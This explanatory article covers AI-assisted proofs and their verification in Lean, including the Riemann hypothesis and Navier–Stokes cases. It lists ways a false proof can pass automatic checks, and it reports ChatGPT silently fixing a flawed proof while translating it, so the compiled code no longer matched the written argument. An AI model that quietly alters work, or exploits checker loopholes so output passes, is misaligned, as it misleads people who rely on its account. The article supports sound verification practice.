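Scientific American reported in early 2026 that AI had helped reclassify about 100 problems as solved since October 2025, mostly by finding old solutions. The total must be higher by late 2026, but the exact figure depends on how much help counts. New solutions are fewer. Feng and colleagues listed ten by early 2026, two of them partial. Chaudhuri and colleagues reported nine in May, and OpenAI announced one that month and three more in August. These total 23, but they leave out others, such as Problem 1196. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey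 of AI-assisted mathematics papers, also warns that its own list is not a definitive count of solved problems.

### The unit distance counterexample

The solution OpenAI announced in May was to a problem specialists had taken seriously for decades. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found that a suitably scaled grid gives about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) for some constant *c*. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero as *n* grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above a fixed positive number.

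OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an unreleased model had disproved the conjecture. The proof shows that for some fixed δ greater than zero, *n* points can be arranged with at least *n*^(1+δ) unit distances for infinitely many values of *n*. It gives no value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton showed that 0.014 works.

The construction generalises Erdős's grid, whose points correspond to the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced this number system with a sequence of larger ones, called number fields. In each, it found many numbers of length one. Adding one of these numbers to a point moves the point by one unit, usually onto another point of the set, so each number produces many unit distances. As the fields get larger, the number of unit distances grows faster than the number of points by a fixed power. An older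 theorem by Golod and Shafarevich guarantees that suitable fields exist.

OpenAI had outside mathematicians check the proof before it announced the result. One of them, Daniel Litt, writes in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) that OpenAI asked him because he knew the Golod–Shafarevich method, and that he soon convinced himself the proof was correct. The *Remarks*, which has nine authors, also gives its own simplified version of the proof. Not all nine checked every detail. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, says he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof closely.

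The check went smoothly partly because the argument was short. Victor Wang, another of the nine, notes that the simplified version takes only a few pages for someone who has had a graduate course in algebraic number theory. He thinks people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer one. The readers could also rely on published theorems about number fields and concentrate on how the model had combined them.

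The slowest step in the DeepMind study was hardly necessary here. Alon believes that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, so an overlooked solution was very unlikely. The question was also clear, since Erdős had offered $500 for either a proof or a disproof. But Melanie Matchett Wood, also one of the nine, points out that the model's paper failed to cite closely related earlier ideas. Hulick (2026), in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*, likewise reports that the result is correct but strains the norms for crediting ideas.

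A computer has since checked most of the argument. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line formal proof in Lean that assumes two older results. Its authors compared the statements of those results with the original papers by hand.

Wood warns that one success doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI tested the model on a collection of Erdős problems but didn't report in its announcement how many of the other answers failed. Wood also believes that the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one a month earlier, though without the model's proof nobody would have had a reason to bring them together. A famous problem can attract nine such experts at short notice, but OpenAI could hardly find as many for each of the 722 mathematical manuscripts it has released together.

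## The Riemann hypothesis: checking a proof of 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859. Alpöge had worked with Claude, and the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with a four-page note and no paper. It was too long for a panel to read, as nine mathematicians had done with the unit distance proof, but establishing that it was correct took only about a day. The developers of Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it on 21 November in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo that finished the same day.

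The Riemann hypothesis, now a theorem, is about the zeta function. This function equals 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … wherever that sum converges, and it extends to all other complex numbers except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the hypothesis matters because it gives the best possible limit on how far the count of primes can differ from its expected value.

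### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof goes all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. As Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, points out, this takes so many steps that people generally leave the checking to a program. Here is a complete, if unambitious, example in Lean:

```
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n
theorem double_two : double 2 = 4 := rfl
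#print axioms double_two
```

The first line defines `double`, which takes a natural number *n* and returns *n* + *n*. In the second line, the text between the colon and `:=` is the statement, and `rfl`, short for reflexivity, is the proof. `rfl` proves that a thing equals itself, which is enough here because both sides work out to 4. If the statement were `double 2 = 5`, the line would not compile.

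In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof is an object of that type, called a proof term. Checking a proof means checking that the term has the right type. Terms for serious theorems are too long to write by hand, so authors write higher-level commands, which a large and complicated part of Lean expands into a term. Nobody has to trust that part, because a much smaller program, the kernel, checks the finished term against fixed rules.

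An author can also leave gaps by writing `sorry` in place of a missing proof. Lean will then compile even `double 2 = 5`, though it prints a warning. It prints no warning if the author declares a false statement to be an axiom, an assumption that needs no proof. The third line of the example reveals both by listing every axiom the theorem depends on. This theorem depends on none. If its proof, or any result it relies on, contained a `sorry`, the list would include `sorryAx`. Ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on three standard axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, another lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal, and the third lets them choose an element from any non-empty collection.

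Checking the list of axioms won't catch a wrong definition. If the first line made `double` return 4 for every input, the theorem would still pass, and only someone who read that line would know that the theorem had nothing to do with doubling.

### A short statement built on old definitions

A person therefore has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, however good the software is. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes only two lines of Lean, which *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces from Mathlib. In words, for every complex number *s*, if zeta of *s* is zero, *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and *s* is not 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 as a precaution, because the zeta function has no value there, but a function in Lean must return something for every input.

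Only one name in those two lines needs an audit: `riemannZeta`, Mathlib's zeta function. A reader doesn't have to study how Mathlib constructs it. *feat (number_theory/zeta_function): relate to Dirichlet series*, the change that brought the statement into Mathlib, also added proofs that the function equals the usual infinite sum where the real part of *s* is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard theorem of complex analysis, only one function has both properties, so `riemannZeta` must be Riemann's zeta function.

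The contributors added the Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis "just for fun". *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it in a journal sixteen months before Alpöge released his proof, so nobody could have adjusted the wording to suit the proof. Specialists in both Lean and number theory had also already examined the statement.

Even a two-line statement can be wrong. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. He writes out what looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. But his version uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

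Longer statements are much harder to audit. Buzzard cites a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions not yet in Mathlib. The AI company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. Even a correct formal statement may not be the question people cared about, and this risk became a dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result.

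### How a false proof can pass

Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* demonstrates the main tricks with seven tiny Lean files that all compile. One contains a valid proof, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one that 1 is prime. Listing the axioms exposes two of the six deceptive files. A third bypasses the kernel during compilation, but replaying its proof through a checker exposes it. The other three tamper with definitions or types and pass every automatic check, including one by a separately written kernel.

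The kernel can also be faulty. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1 if one keeps halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), reports that the kernel failed to check one part of certain nested definitions. An author could put a meaningless expression there and derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report of the bug.

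The usual defence is to export the proof term as plain data and have a different program check it. But Kumar's file also passed a copy of nanoda, the main outside checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) used this to question the whole practice, comparing storing proof terms to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a kernel had accepted.

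De Moura answered that the file had exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program, and that nanoda's had been fixed a week before anyone reported Lean's. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the file. A researcher at OpenAI then helped search Lean's kernel for more bugs with an AI specialised in security, and nanoda caught every one they found. These bugs were found through deliberate searches, not through false theorems that somebody had believed, but they supply the kind of case Paulson was missing. They also show that an outdated checker gives much weaker protection than a current one.

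Since October, Lean has come with a stronger defence, a checker called con-leche that has a formal proof of its soundness. Any collection of proofs it accepts must be consistent, provided set theory is. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, says the proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but not in the compiler that turns it into a running program. The developers therefore also translated the checker into Rust, as con-ron, because the same fault is very unlikely to exist in both languages' compilers.

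Claude wrote con-leche and its soundness proof under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, so Claude contributed to both the Riemann proof and one of the programs that checked it. Lean's official kernel checks con-leche's soundness proof, which makes the argument slightly circular. nanoda is useful here because it has a different author and history. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) adds that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being told to.

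Some faults are outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug in how Lean splits strings of text, which made it show a nonsensical proof of Fermat's theorem with blue ticks, as if it were valid. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, the version Alpöge's proof was built for, so a tick on the screen would not have been enough to confirm that proof. Nanoda avoids the bug because it reads the exported proof without running Lean's string code.

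### One day of checking

Eight days before the release, Buzzard had posted questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. The communities worked through them in order, checking whether the formal statement was right, whether the code compiled, whether it proved that statement, and whether the proof was valid or exploited a bug in the checker.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had most of the answers by the evening of 20 November. The table lists the checks he had completed by 22:05 UTC. The proof passed all of them.

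| Check | Time and hardware | What it could have exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | Finished at 16:43 UTC | A step that doesn't work |
| List the axioms | | A `sorry` or an invented axiom |
| Compare 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies | | A doctored definition |
| Replay every file through Lean's kernel | Finished at about 18:17 UTC | A step that had bypassed the kernel |
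| Check the exported proof with nanoda | 28 minutes on 80 processor threads | A bug in Lean's kernel |
| Check the exported proof with con-leche | 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads | A bug in the kernel or in Lean's logic |
| Check every file with lean4lean, another kernel | Finished at about 21:55 UTC | A bug in Lean's kernel |
| Match the theorems against a separate file of statements | | A proof of something else |

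Five files hit lean4lean's step limit and passed once Sutherland raised it. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean stopped without accepting or rejecting the proof, because it uses a kind of definition they did not yet support. Sutherland used con-leche's newest development version instead. Lean's own kernel was still checking the exported file that evening because it can use only one thread.

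By the next day, Lean's kernel, con-ron and several checkers contributed by others had also accepted the export. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. Two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis.

Checking an exported proof is also safer than compiling a Lean project, because the export is only data, while compiling runs the project's code, which could in principle delete files or interfere with the checker's memory. This export takes up 7.7 gigabytes compressed and about 62 unpacked. Checking it with con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes of memory, which is more than most laptops have but ordinary for a university server. nanoda's run amounts to about 37 hours of single-threaded work, and con-leche's to three and a half.

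At Waterloo, Rubinstein repeated the work from the files Alpöge had published. He scanned the source for unproved assumptions, compiled everything, listed the axioms, replayed every file through Lean's kernel, and had nanoda check the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the main results depend. No step produced an error. The communities' certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis, but Rubinstein checked all five main theorems in the release, as Sutherland had. They include the generalized hypothesis, which extends the same statement about zeros to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe, for example, how many primes end in 7.

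Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, a product of the company that employs Alpöge. This connection would be a concern if readers had to take their word for the results, but both published their logs and the means to repeat the checks. Sutherland also published digital fingerprints of the files. With this material available, others would soon have discovered a false report.

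A human-written proof of the same hypothesis appeared at about the same time and had a very different reception. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, and that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. With a prose proof, a specialist has to decide whether each reported problem is real and whether the author can repair it, which can't be settled by a few minutes of computation on a server.

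### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted *grh-lean*, a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines in 794 files, less than 1/200 the length of the original. A second edition, meant for readers, has about 300,000 lines.

The theorem statements are identical, so nobody had to audit them again. Rubinstein compiled the compact edition, listed its axioms and replayed it through Lean's kernel. He then ran Lean's strictest command, which compares the statements and checks the proof with six kernels in turn. The run took five hours, and all six accepted the proof. His cluster didn't allow the command's usual sandbox, but Sutherland ran it with the sandbox and got the same result.

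The short version adds little certainty to a theorem that so many programs had already checked. It is mainly useful to people who want to study the argument or build on it. It also shows that the number of lines has become a poor measure of difficulty, since the original was evidently full of material the proof did not need.

### What formal proofs used to cost

Before 2025 people did nearly all of this writing by hand. In 1998 Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Referees worked on the proof for years and reported that they were 99% certain of it, so Hales organised a formal proof to settle the matter, which took about 20 work-years. The Liquid Tensor Experiment began in December 2020, when the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal proof of a theorem by him and Dustin Clausen, because he wanted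 to be sure of the argument. A team led by Johan Commelin finished it in July 2022.

Verifying software took no less work. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, recalls that the engineers who verified seL4, the core of an operating system, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the program.

| Formal proof | Completed | Work | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | 2014 | About 20 work-years | About 500,000 |
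| Liquid Tensor Experiment | 2022 | A team, for about 19 months | |
| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions | March 2026 | AI | 500,000, later cut to 200,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | September 2026 | AI agents and one researcher, for 11 days | 13 million |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, second version | November 2026 | 1,000 AI agents, for 28.7 hours | About 1.9 million |

Buzzard had a five-year, £1 million grant to formalise a large part of Fermat's Last Theorem when Anthropic formalised all of it. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he wonders whether Anthropic's 11-day effort cost more than his grant. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agents produced roughly 6 billion tokens (the word fragments by which companies bill for AI output), but doesn't give a price. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) adds that the agents proved 29,500 intermediate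 theorems, whereas Andrew Wiles's original paper had 129 pages.

The November version used a third as many tokens, but its agents started with a list of 60 statements to prove, the definitions they needed, and 47 results already proved in September. The time fell from 11 days to 29 hours partly because the agents had less planning to do.

Costs are known for some smaller problems. DeepMind's Erdős proofs in Lean, for example, cost a few hundred dollars per problem. Mathematicians spent no time on failed attempts, because Lean had already rejected them.

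Some of the burden of checking has moved to hardware. Buzzard ran out of memory when he first tried to compile the September proof, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Even on that machine, compiling took nearly 20 times as long as all of Mathlib. De Moura mentions one project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says the current way of running outside checkers will not scale to that size. His team is working on more compact exports and on checkers that recheck only what has changed.

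### What mathematicians still have to do

Mathematicians understood the proof of Fermat's theorem three decades before it was formalised. Number theorists had read and taught Wiles's argument, and Buzzard was already 99.9% sure of it, so he writes that they learned essentially nothing mathematical from the formalisation. With the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians knew that the proof was correct before they could explain it. That may be enough for someone verifying a program because, as Langley points out, once the statement is right, it matters only that a proof exists. Mathematicians usually want to learn from a proof why a statement is true and what else the same idea could prove, and some regard proof as a social process that isn't complete until other people have absorbed the argument.

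Alpöge thought a prose version would be unreadable, so he did not publish one. He first said it ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000. The general approach is at least recognisable. Alpöge describes it as a descendant of a method that Stepanov used on a simpler analogue of the hypothesis. According to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, quoted in Quanta Magazine, the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

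Rubinstein has begun writing a guide to the proof in ordinary mathematical prose, with help from three companies' AI models. The 265-page draft of 22 November derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It then reduces the inequality to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms. The guide doesn't prove any of the thirteen outright, and it takes some of what it needs from the Lean code. The explanation is still incomplete at these thirteen hypotheses, but this doesn't cast doubt on the theorem, because the Lean proof has no such gaps.

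Someone has to write out those arguments in a form that a specialist can follow, and pick out the few important ideas from the routine ones. Mathematicians also have to work out which of those ideas are new. Rubinstein's draft includes a survey of the published results that the Lean code uses, but a proof checker cannot distinguish a new idea from one that a number theorist had twenty years ago. Torres's digest quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who accepts Lean's check as the strongest available and expects distilling the ideas to take years.

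## Navier–Stokes and the question of what was actually proved

Specialists had examined the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone had a proof, so it was easy to decide whether it matched the intended meaning. Two earlier disputes in 2026, both over results from OpenAI, were harder to settle. In one, people disagreed about whether a formal theorem answered the intended question. In the other, a formal proof differed from the written proof that OpenAI had published with it.

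### A theorem about a number that doesn't exist

Suppose a textbook defines *n* as the least natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1), and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give an example that can be shortened to this:

```
import Mathlib
def NotASum (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n
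noncomputable def least : ℕ := sInf {n | NotASum n}
noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (least + 1)
theorem square_r : (r + 1)^2 = r^2 + 2*r + 1 := by ring
```

Lean accepts the theorem, but the textbook passage makes no sense. Every natural number *n* is the sum of *n* and 0, so the number the passage defines does not exist. `sInf` returns the smallest member of a set, or 0 if the set is empty. The code therefore sets `least` to 0 and `r` to 1, and the formula holds for every number, including 1. A faithful translator would have stopped at the third line and asked for a proof that the set is not empty.

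AI translators regularly make such mistakes, though good systems don't make them often. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that translated 20 mathematical papers into Lean and proved every statement. Two experts compared each translation with its paper and judged 473 of the 494 statements (95.7%) faithful. The other 21, about one per paper, also had complete proofs that compiled.

Meta had much worse results in spring 2026, when it announced that it had translated 26 textbooks. It had relied mainly on other AI models to check that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, who looked at one book in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements. He could not find a single formalisation without a fatal error.

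Experts don't always agree on what counts as a faithful translation. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) reports a test in which one source sentence was false as written. Human reviewers accepted a literal translation of it and rejected a version that added the missing condition. The reviewers of *Paper2Lean* would probably have allowed the addition if the rest of the paper supported it.

### Ten results and 218 new definitions

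On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, most on problems open for decades. Each came with a Lean proof that had no gaps and used only the three standard axioms. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) measured how much of this material a person would still have to read.

| Part of the release | Amount |
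|---|---|
| Proofs that Lean checks | 20.6 MB |
| Statements that people must audit | 55.6 KB |
| Theorem statements | 38 |
| Definitions written for those statements | 218 |

OpenAI put the statements in separate files to make them easier to audit, and they make up only about a quarter of one per cent of the code. The definitions are harder to audit. People have already examined Mathlib's definitions, but a new definition hasn't had that scrutiny, so the auditor has to compare it with the standard meaning of the term. The result on spherical codes has 60 new definitions, and the one on multicolour Ramsey numbers has three. The total number of new definitions doesn't separate those that duplicate Mathlib's from those that Mathlib lacks, so it doesn't show how many OpenAI could have avoided.

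Kallel and El Louadi separate three layers of verification. *Derivational validity* means that every step follows from the rules, which the kernel checks. *Representational fidelity* means that the formal statement, with all its definitions, has the same meaning as the informal question. *Epistemic significance* covers whether the result is new and matters. The theorem about *r* is valid but not faithful. A formal proof of a result already in print could be both valid and faithful, but it would not be new.

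They also list six ways in which a formal statement can differ from the intended one:

| Type of mismatch | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers in the wrong order | In the Kepler proof, a constant in the bound on density could differ from one packing to another, though the intended statement had one constant for all |
| A substitute for the original target | The Kepler project formalised density in a finite container and recovered the usual statement by an informal argument |
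| New versions of standard definitions | The 218 definitions in OpenAI's release |
| A narrower range of objects | A property that the formal statement tests only on spaces up to a certain size |
| A condition proved for a construction that may not be the intended one | The dispute over Connes's conjecture |
| A home-made model of computation | OpenAI's result on the closest vector problem defines its own Turing machines and its own version of the complexity class NP |

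Some mismatches are harmless. Both versions of the Kepler constant give the right limit on density as the container grows, so neither order of the quantifiers allows a denser packing. But Lean accepts both versions, so an auditor has to work out that the difference is harmless.

OpenAI's records describe the release as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that AI agents, not people, had compared the statements with the original problems. Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that someone at the company may still have read them. They argue that people will fall further behind as the number of such releases grows. OpenAI reported a cost of under $2,000 per problem, and that cost is falling, while the time a specialist needs for an audit is not. Lean has also removed a check that used to happen as a by-product of refereeing. A referee who followed a written proof step by step would usually notice if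 the theorem made no sense, but nobody has to follow a proof that a computer has checked.

Kallel and El Louadi also argue that no program can take over the audit. To prove that a formal statement matches an informal question, a program would first need a formal version of the question. Someone would then have to decide whether that version was faithful, which is the original problem again. They conclude that the checking always ends in a human judgement.

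The argument shows that nobody can *prove* fidelity in Lean, but not that the final judgement has to be human. An AI model can also read an informal question and a formal statement and give a fallible opinion on whether they match. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, uses two AI reviewers for each formal statement. One compares it with the source clause by clause, and the other looks for a loophole that would make it easy to prove or refute. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), one model translates the Lean statement back into literal English without correcting any errors, and another compares the result with the original. How far people can rely on such reviewers depends on how many bad statements they let through. Meta's experience is a warning, but it comes from one project, and McCarthy examined only one of its books.

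### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

The fourth result, a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, was the one people were still arguing about four weeks later. Every group has an associated algebra of operators, called its von Neumann algebra, and different groups often have the same one. Alain Connes conjectured that this can't happen for groups that meet two conditions. The group must have a property known as property (T), and every element except the identity must have infinitely many conjugates. The conjugates of an element *x* are the elements *gxg*⁻¹, where *g* is any element of the group.

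Within a day, a critique claimed that OpenAI's groups did not have infinitely many conjugates where they should. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted it, and other readers found an apparent error in the critique's group theory. The critique seemed to be machine-generated, and the institution named on it appeared to exist only as a website. By the end of August, at least three AI-generated counterexamples to the conjecture were circulating, from different laboratories, and some participants were asking language models which side was right. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) notes that a criticism also needs checking against the manuscript before it counts as evidence of a mistake.

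Kallel and El Louadi take no side, but they report a detail that undermines the critique. The formal statement includes the condition on conjugates, defined in the standard way, so the kernel has checked that OpenAI's groups satisfy it. If the proof had applied a lemma to the wrong kind of group, as the critics suspected, it would not have compiled. The objection concerns the proof's validity, which Lean settles, so the fifth type in the table is not really a mismatch of meaning in this case.

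The main thing to audit is the other definitions in the statement's 223 lines. The usual definition of property (T), for example, covers all the ways a group can act on Hilbert spaces, which can have infinite dimension. OpenAI's version covers only Hilbert spaces in the same "universe" as the group. Universes are the levels into which Lean sorts objects by size. The restriction looks harmless for countable groups, because a countable group that fails the condition on an enormous space also fails it on a smaller part of that space, and Lean's lowest universe already includes spaces of that smaller size. A specialist in von Neumann algebras who reads Lean could check the remaining definitions in the same way. Kallel and El Louadi estimate that this would take days, and they found no public record that anyone had done it. The formal theorem is proved, but people had yet to agree on whether it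 refutes Connes's conjecture.

### What OpenAI proved about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u**·∇)**u** = *ν*∇²**u** − ∇*p* + **f**  and  ∇·**u** = 0

where **u** is the velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, *ν* is the viscosity and **f** is an outside force such as gravity. The first equation is Newton's second law. Its left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and its right side adds up internal friction, differences in pressure and the outside force. The second equation says that the fluid cannot be compressed.

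Viscosity tends to smooth out the motion. The open question was whether a flow that starts smoothly can still "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so the equations would stop describing a real fluid at that point. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution. Charles Fefferman wrote the official problem description, which lists four statements. Proving any one of them would solve the problem.

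| Statement | Where the fluid is | Outside force | What it says | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of space | None | A smooth flow always stays smooth | Open |
| B | Space that repeats in every direction | None | The same | Open |
| C | All of space | Allowed | For some smooth start and smooth force, no smooth flow with finite energy lasts forever | Proved |
| D | Space that repeats in every direction | Allowed | The same | Proved |

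OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) announced a proof of statements C and D of the problem. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing and checking a Lean version. The written version is 166 pages long, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026).

The theorem is that a smooth outside force can make a fluid that starts at rest blow up in finite time, even though its total energy stays finite. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) adds that the result holds at every fixed viscosity. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up as it shrinks.

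The word "smooth" in this statement matters because without it, anyone could write down a flow that blows up, put it into the first equation and call whatever was left over the outside force. That force would normally become infinite along with the flow. In OpenAI's construction, the huge terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth. An auditor of the Lean statement must therefore check that it requires the force to be smooth at the moment of blow-up and not only before it, since a version without that requirement would also compile but be nearly worthless.

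### Two different proofs of the same theorem

The best-known objection to OpenAI's formalisation is about the proof, not this statement. On 6 October, Bastounis and colleagues pointed out two places where the Lean proof differs from the written one.

The first difference between the written proof and the Lean proof is in Lemma 8.6, which bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation. To control *m* derivatives of the solution, the written proof needs *m* + 4 derivatives of the input, while the Lean proof needs *m* + 5. Both proofs bound an infinite sum over pairs of whole numbers. In the written proof, the terms shrink like the inverse cube of their distance from the origin, which is just fast enough for the sum to be finite. The Lean proof uses the inverse fourth power, which requires one more derivative.

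The second difference is in the part of the proof that rules out other solutions. Statement C says that no smooth flow lasts forever, so besides showing one flow that blows up, the proof must show that the same start and force cannot produce a different flow that stays smooth. As part of this step, both versions bound an integral that involves the pressure, but their methods and bounds differ. The written proof cites a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof instead uses a simpler fact about the transform, which adds a term to its bound.

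These differences are real, but neither is an error in the theorem. The Lean proof reaches its conclusion with the weaker bound in Lemma 8.6, so the extra derivative does not invalidate that proof. Bastounis and colleagues accept this, writing that the Lean code "merely tells us that the theorem is correct", but they make no claim about whether the written proof is right. Reed (2026), in *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift*, still calls the change in the lemma an error and advises against treating the result as settled until the dispute is over.

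The Lean proof cannot establish that the argument in the 166 pages is correct. Bastounis and colleagues show why with a small example. They gave ChatGPT a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, with a false proof that factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². The correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT corrected the factors without saying so and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that the Lean code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was sound. An AI system that keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it can repair or replace the argument in this way with any revision.

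This makes no difference to anyone who wants to know whether fluids can blow up under a smooth force, but it matters to mathematicians who want to learn the method from the paper or reuse one of its lemmas. The Lean proof does not verify the exact bound in Lemma 8.6, so referees still have to read the written proof, and comparing it with the code is slow. Bastounis and colleagues call their own comparison of two passages "delicate and highly time consuming", although GPT-6 Astra described each mismatch in a little over three minutes once they had told it where to look.

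OpenAI describes its code repository as containing formalisations of "the results presented in" the paper. Bastounis and colleagues read this as a promise that the Lean code follows the paper throughout, but it could also mean only that the code proves the same main theorems. Reed's article of 8 October includes no reply from OpenAI and leaves open whether the company will revise the code or defend it.

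### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also make a second, much broader claim that faithful translation into Lean is "harder than any computational problem". Their argument extends the example of the number that doesn't exist. In that example, it was easy to see that every natural number is a sum of two others. But suppose a text defines *n* as the least number for which some complicated polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers. A faithful translator has to find out whether such an *n* exists before translating the text.

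No program can always do this. The solution to Hilbert's tenth problem, completed in 1970, showed that no program can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers. That task is as hard as the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. Deciding whether some *n* leaves the equation without a solution is harder still, and Bastounis and colleagues prove that even a machine that could solve the halting problem would sometimes fail at it.

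They then complicate the definition of *n* by alternating "for every" and "there exists". Each extra alternation gives a harder problem. They measure difficulty by how many nested limits a program would need to take to reach the answer. The halting problem needs one limit, and the problem about polynomial equations needs two. Since the alternations can go on indefinitely, no fixed number of limits is enough for all of these problems. They claim that a translator that always had to return either a faithful translation or a correct refusal would have to solve problems harder than any that a finite number of limits can solve.

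The mathematics has little bearing on ordinary practice. It rules out a translator that is right about every possible text, but a translator could fail on these artificial definitions and still handle every paper that mathematicians have written. Human translators face the same limit, since they can't solve the halting problem either. Much of the difficulty also comes from requiring a verdict. In normal mathematics, an author who defines the least number with some property has to show that one exists. If the author hasn't, a translator can ask for the missing proof or add "if such a number exists" to the theorem, without deciding whether it does.

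For the Navier–Stokes result, people only had to compare one formal statement with one official problem. They did not need a translator that works on every text, and the impossibility theorem does not make any single comparison hard. The paper's useful warning is that a program that stops as soon as Lean accepts its output has not checked the output's meaning, as the short example with *r* already shows.

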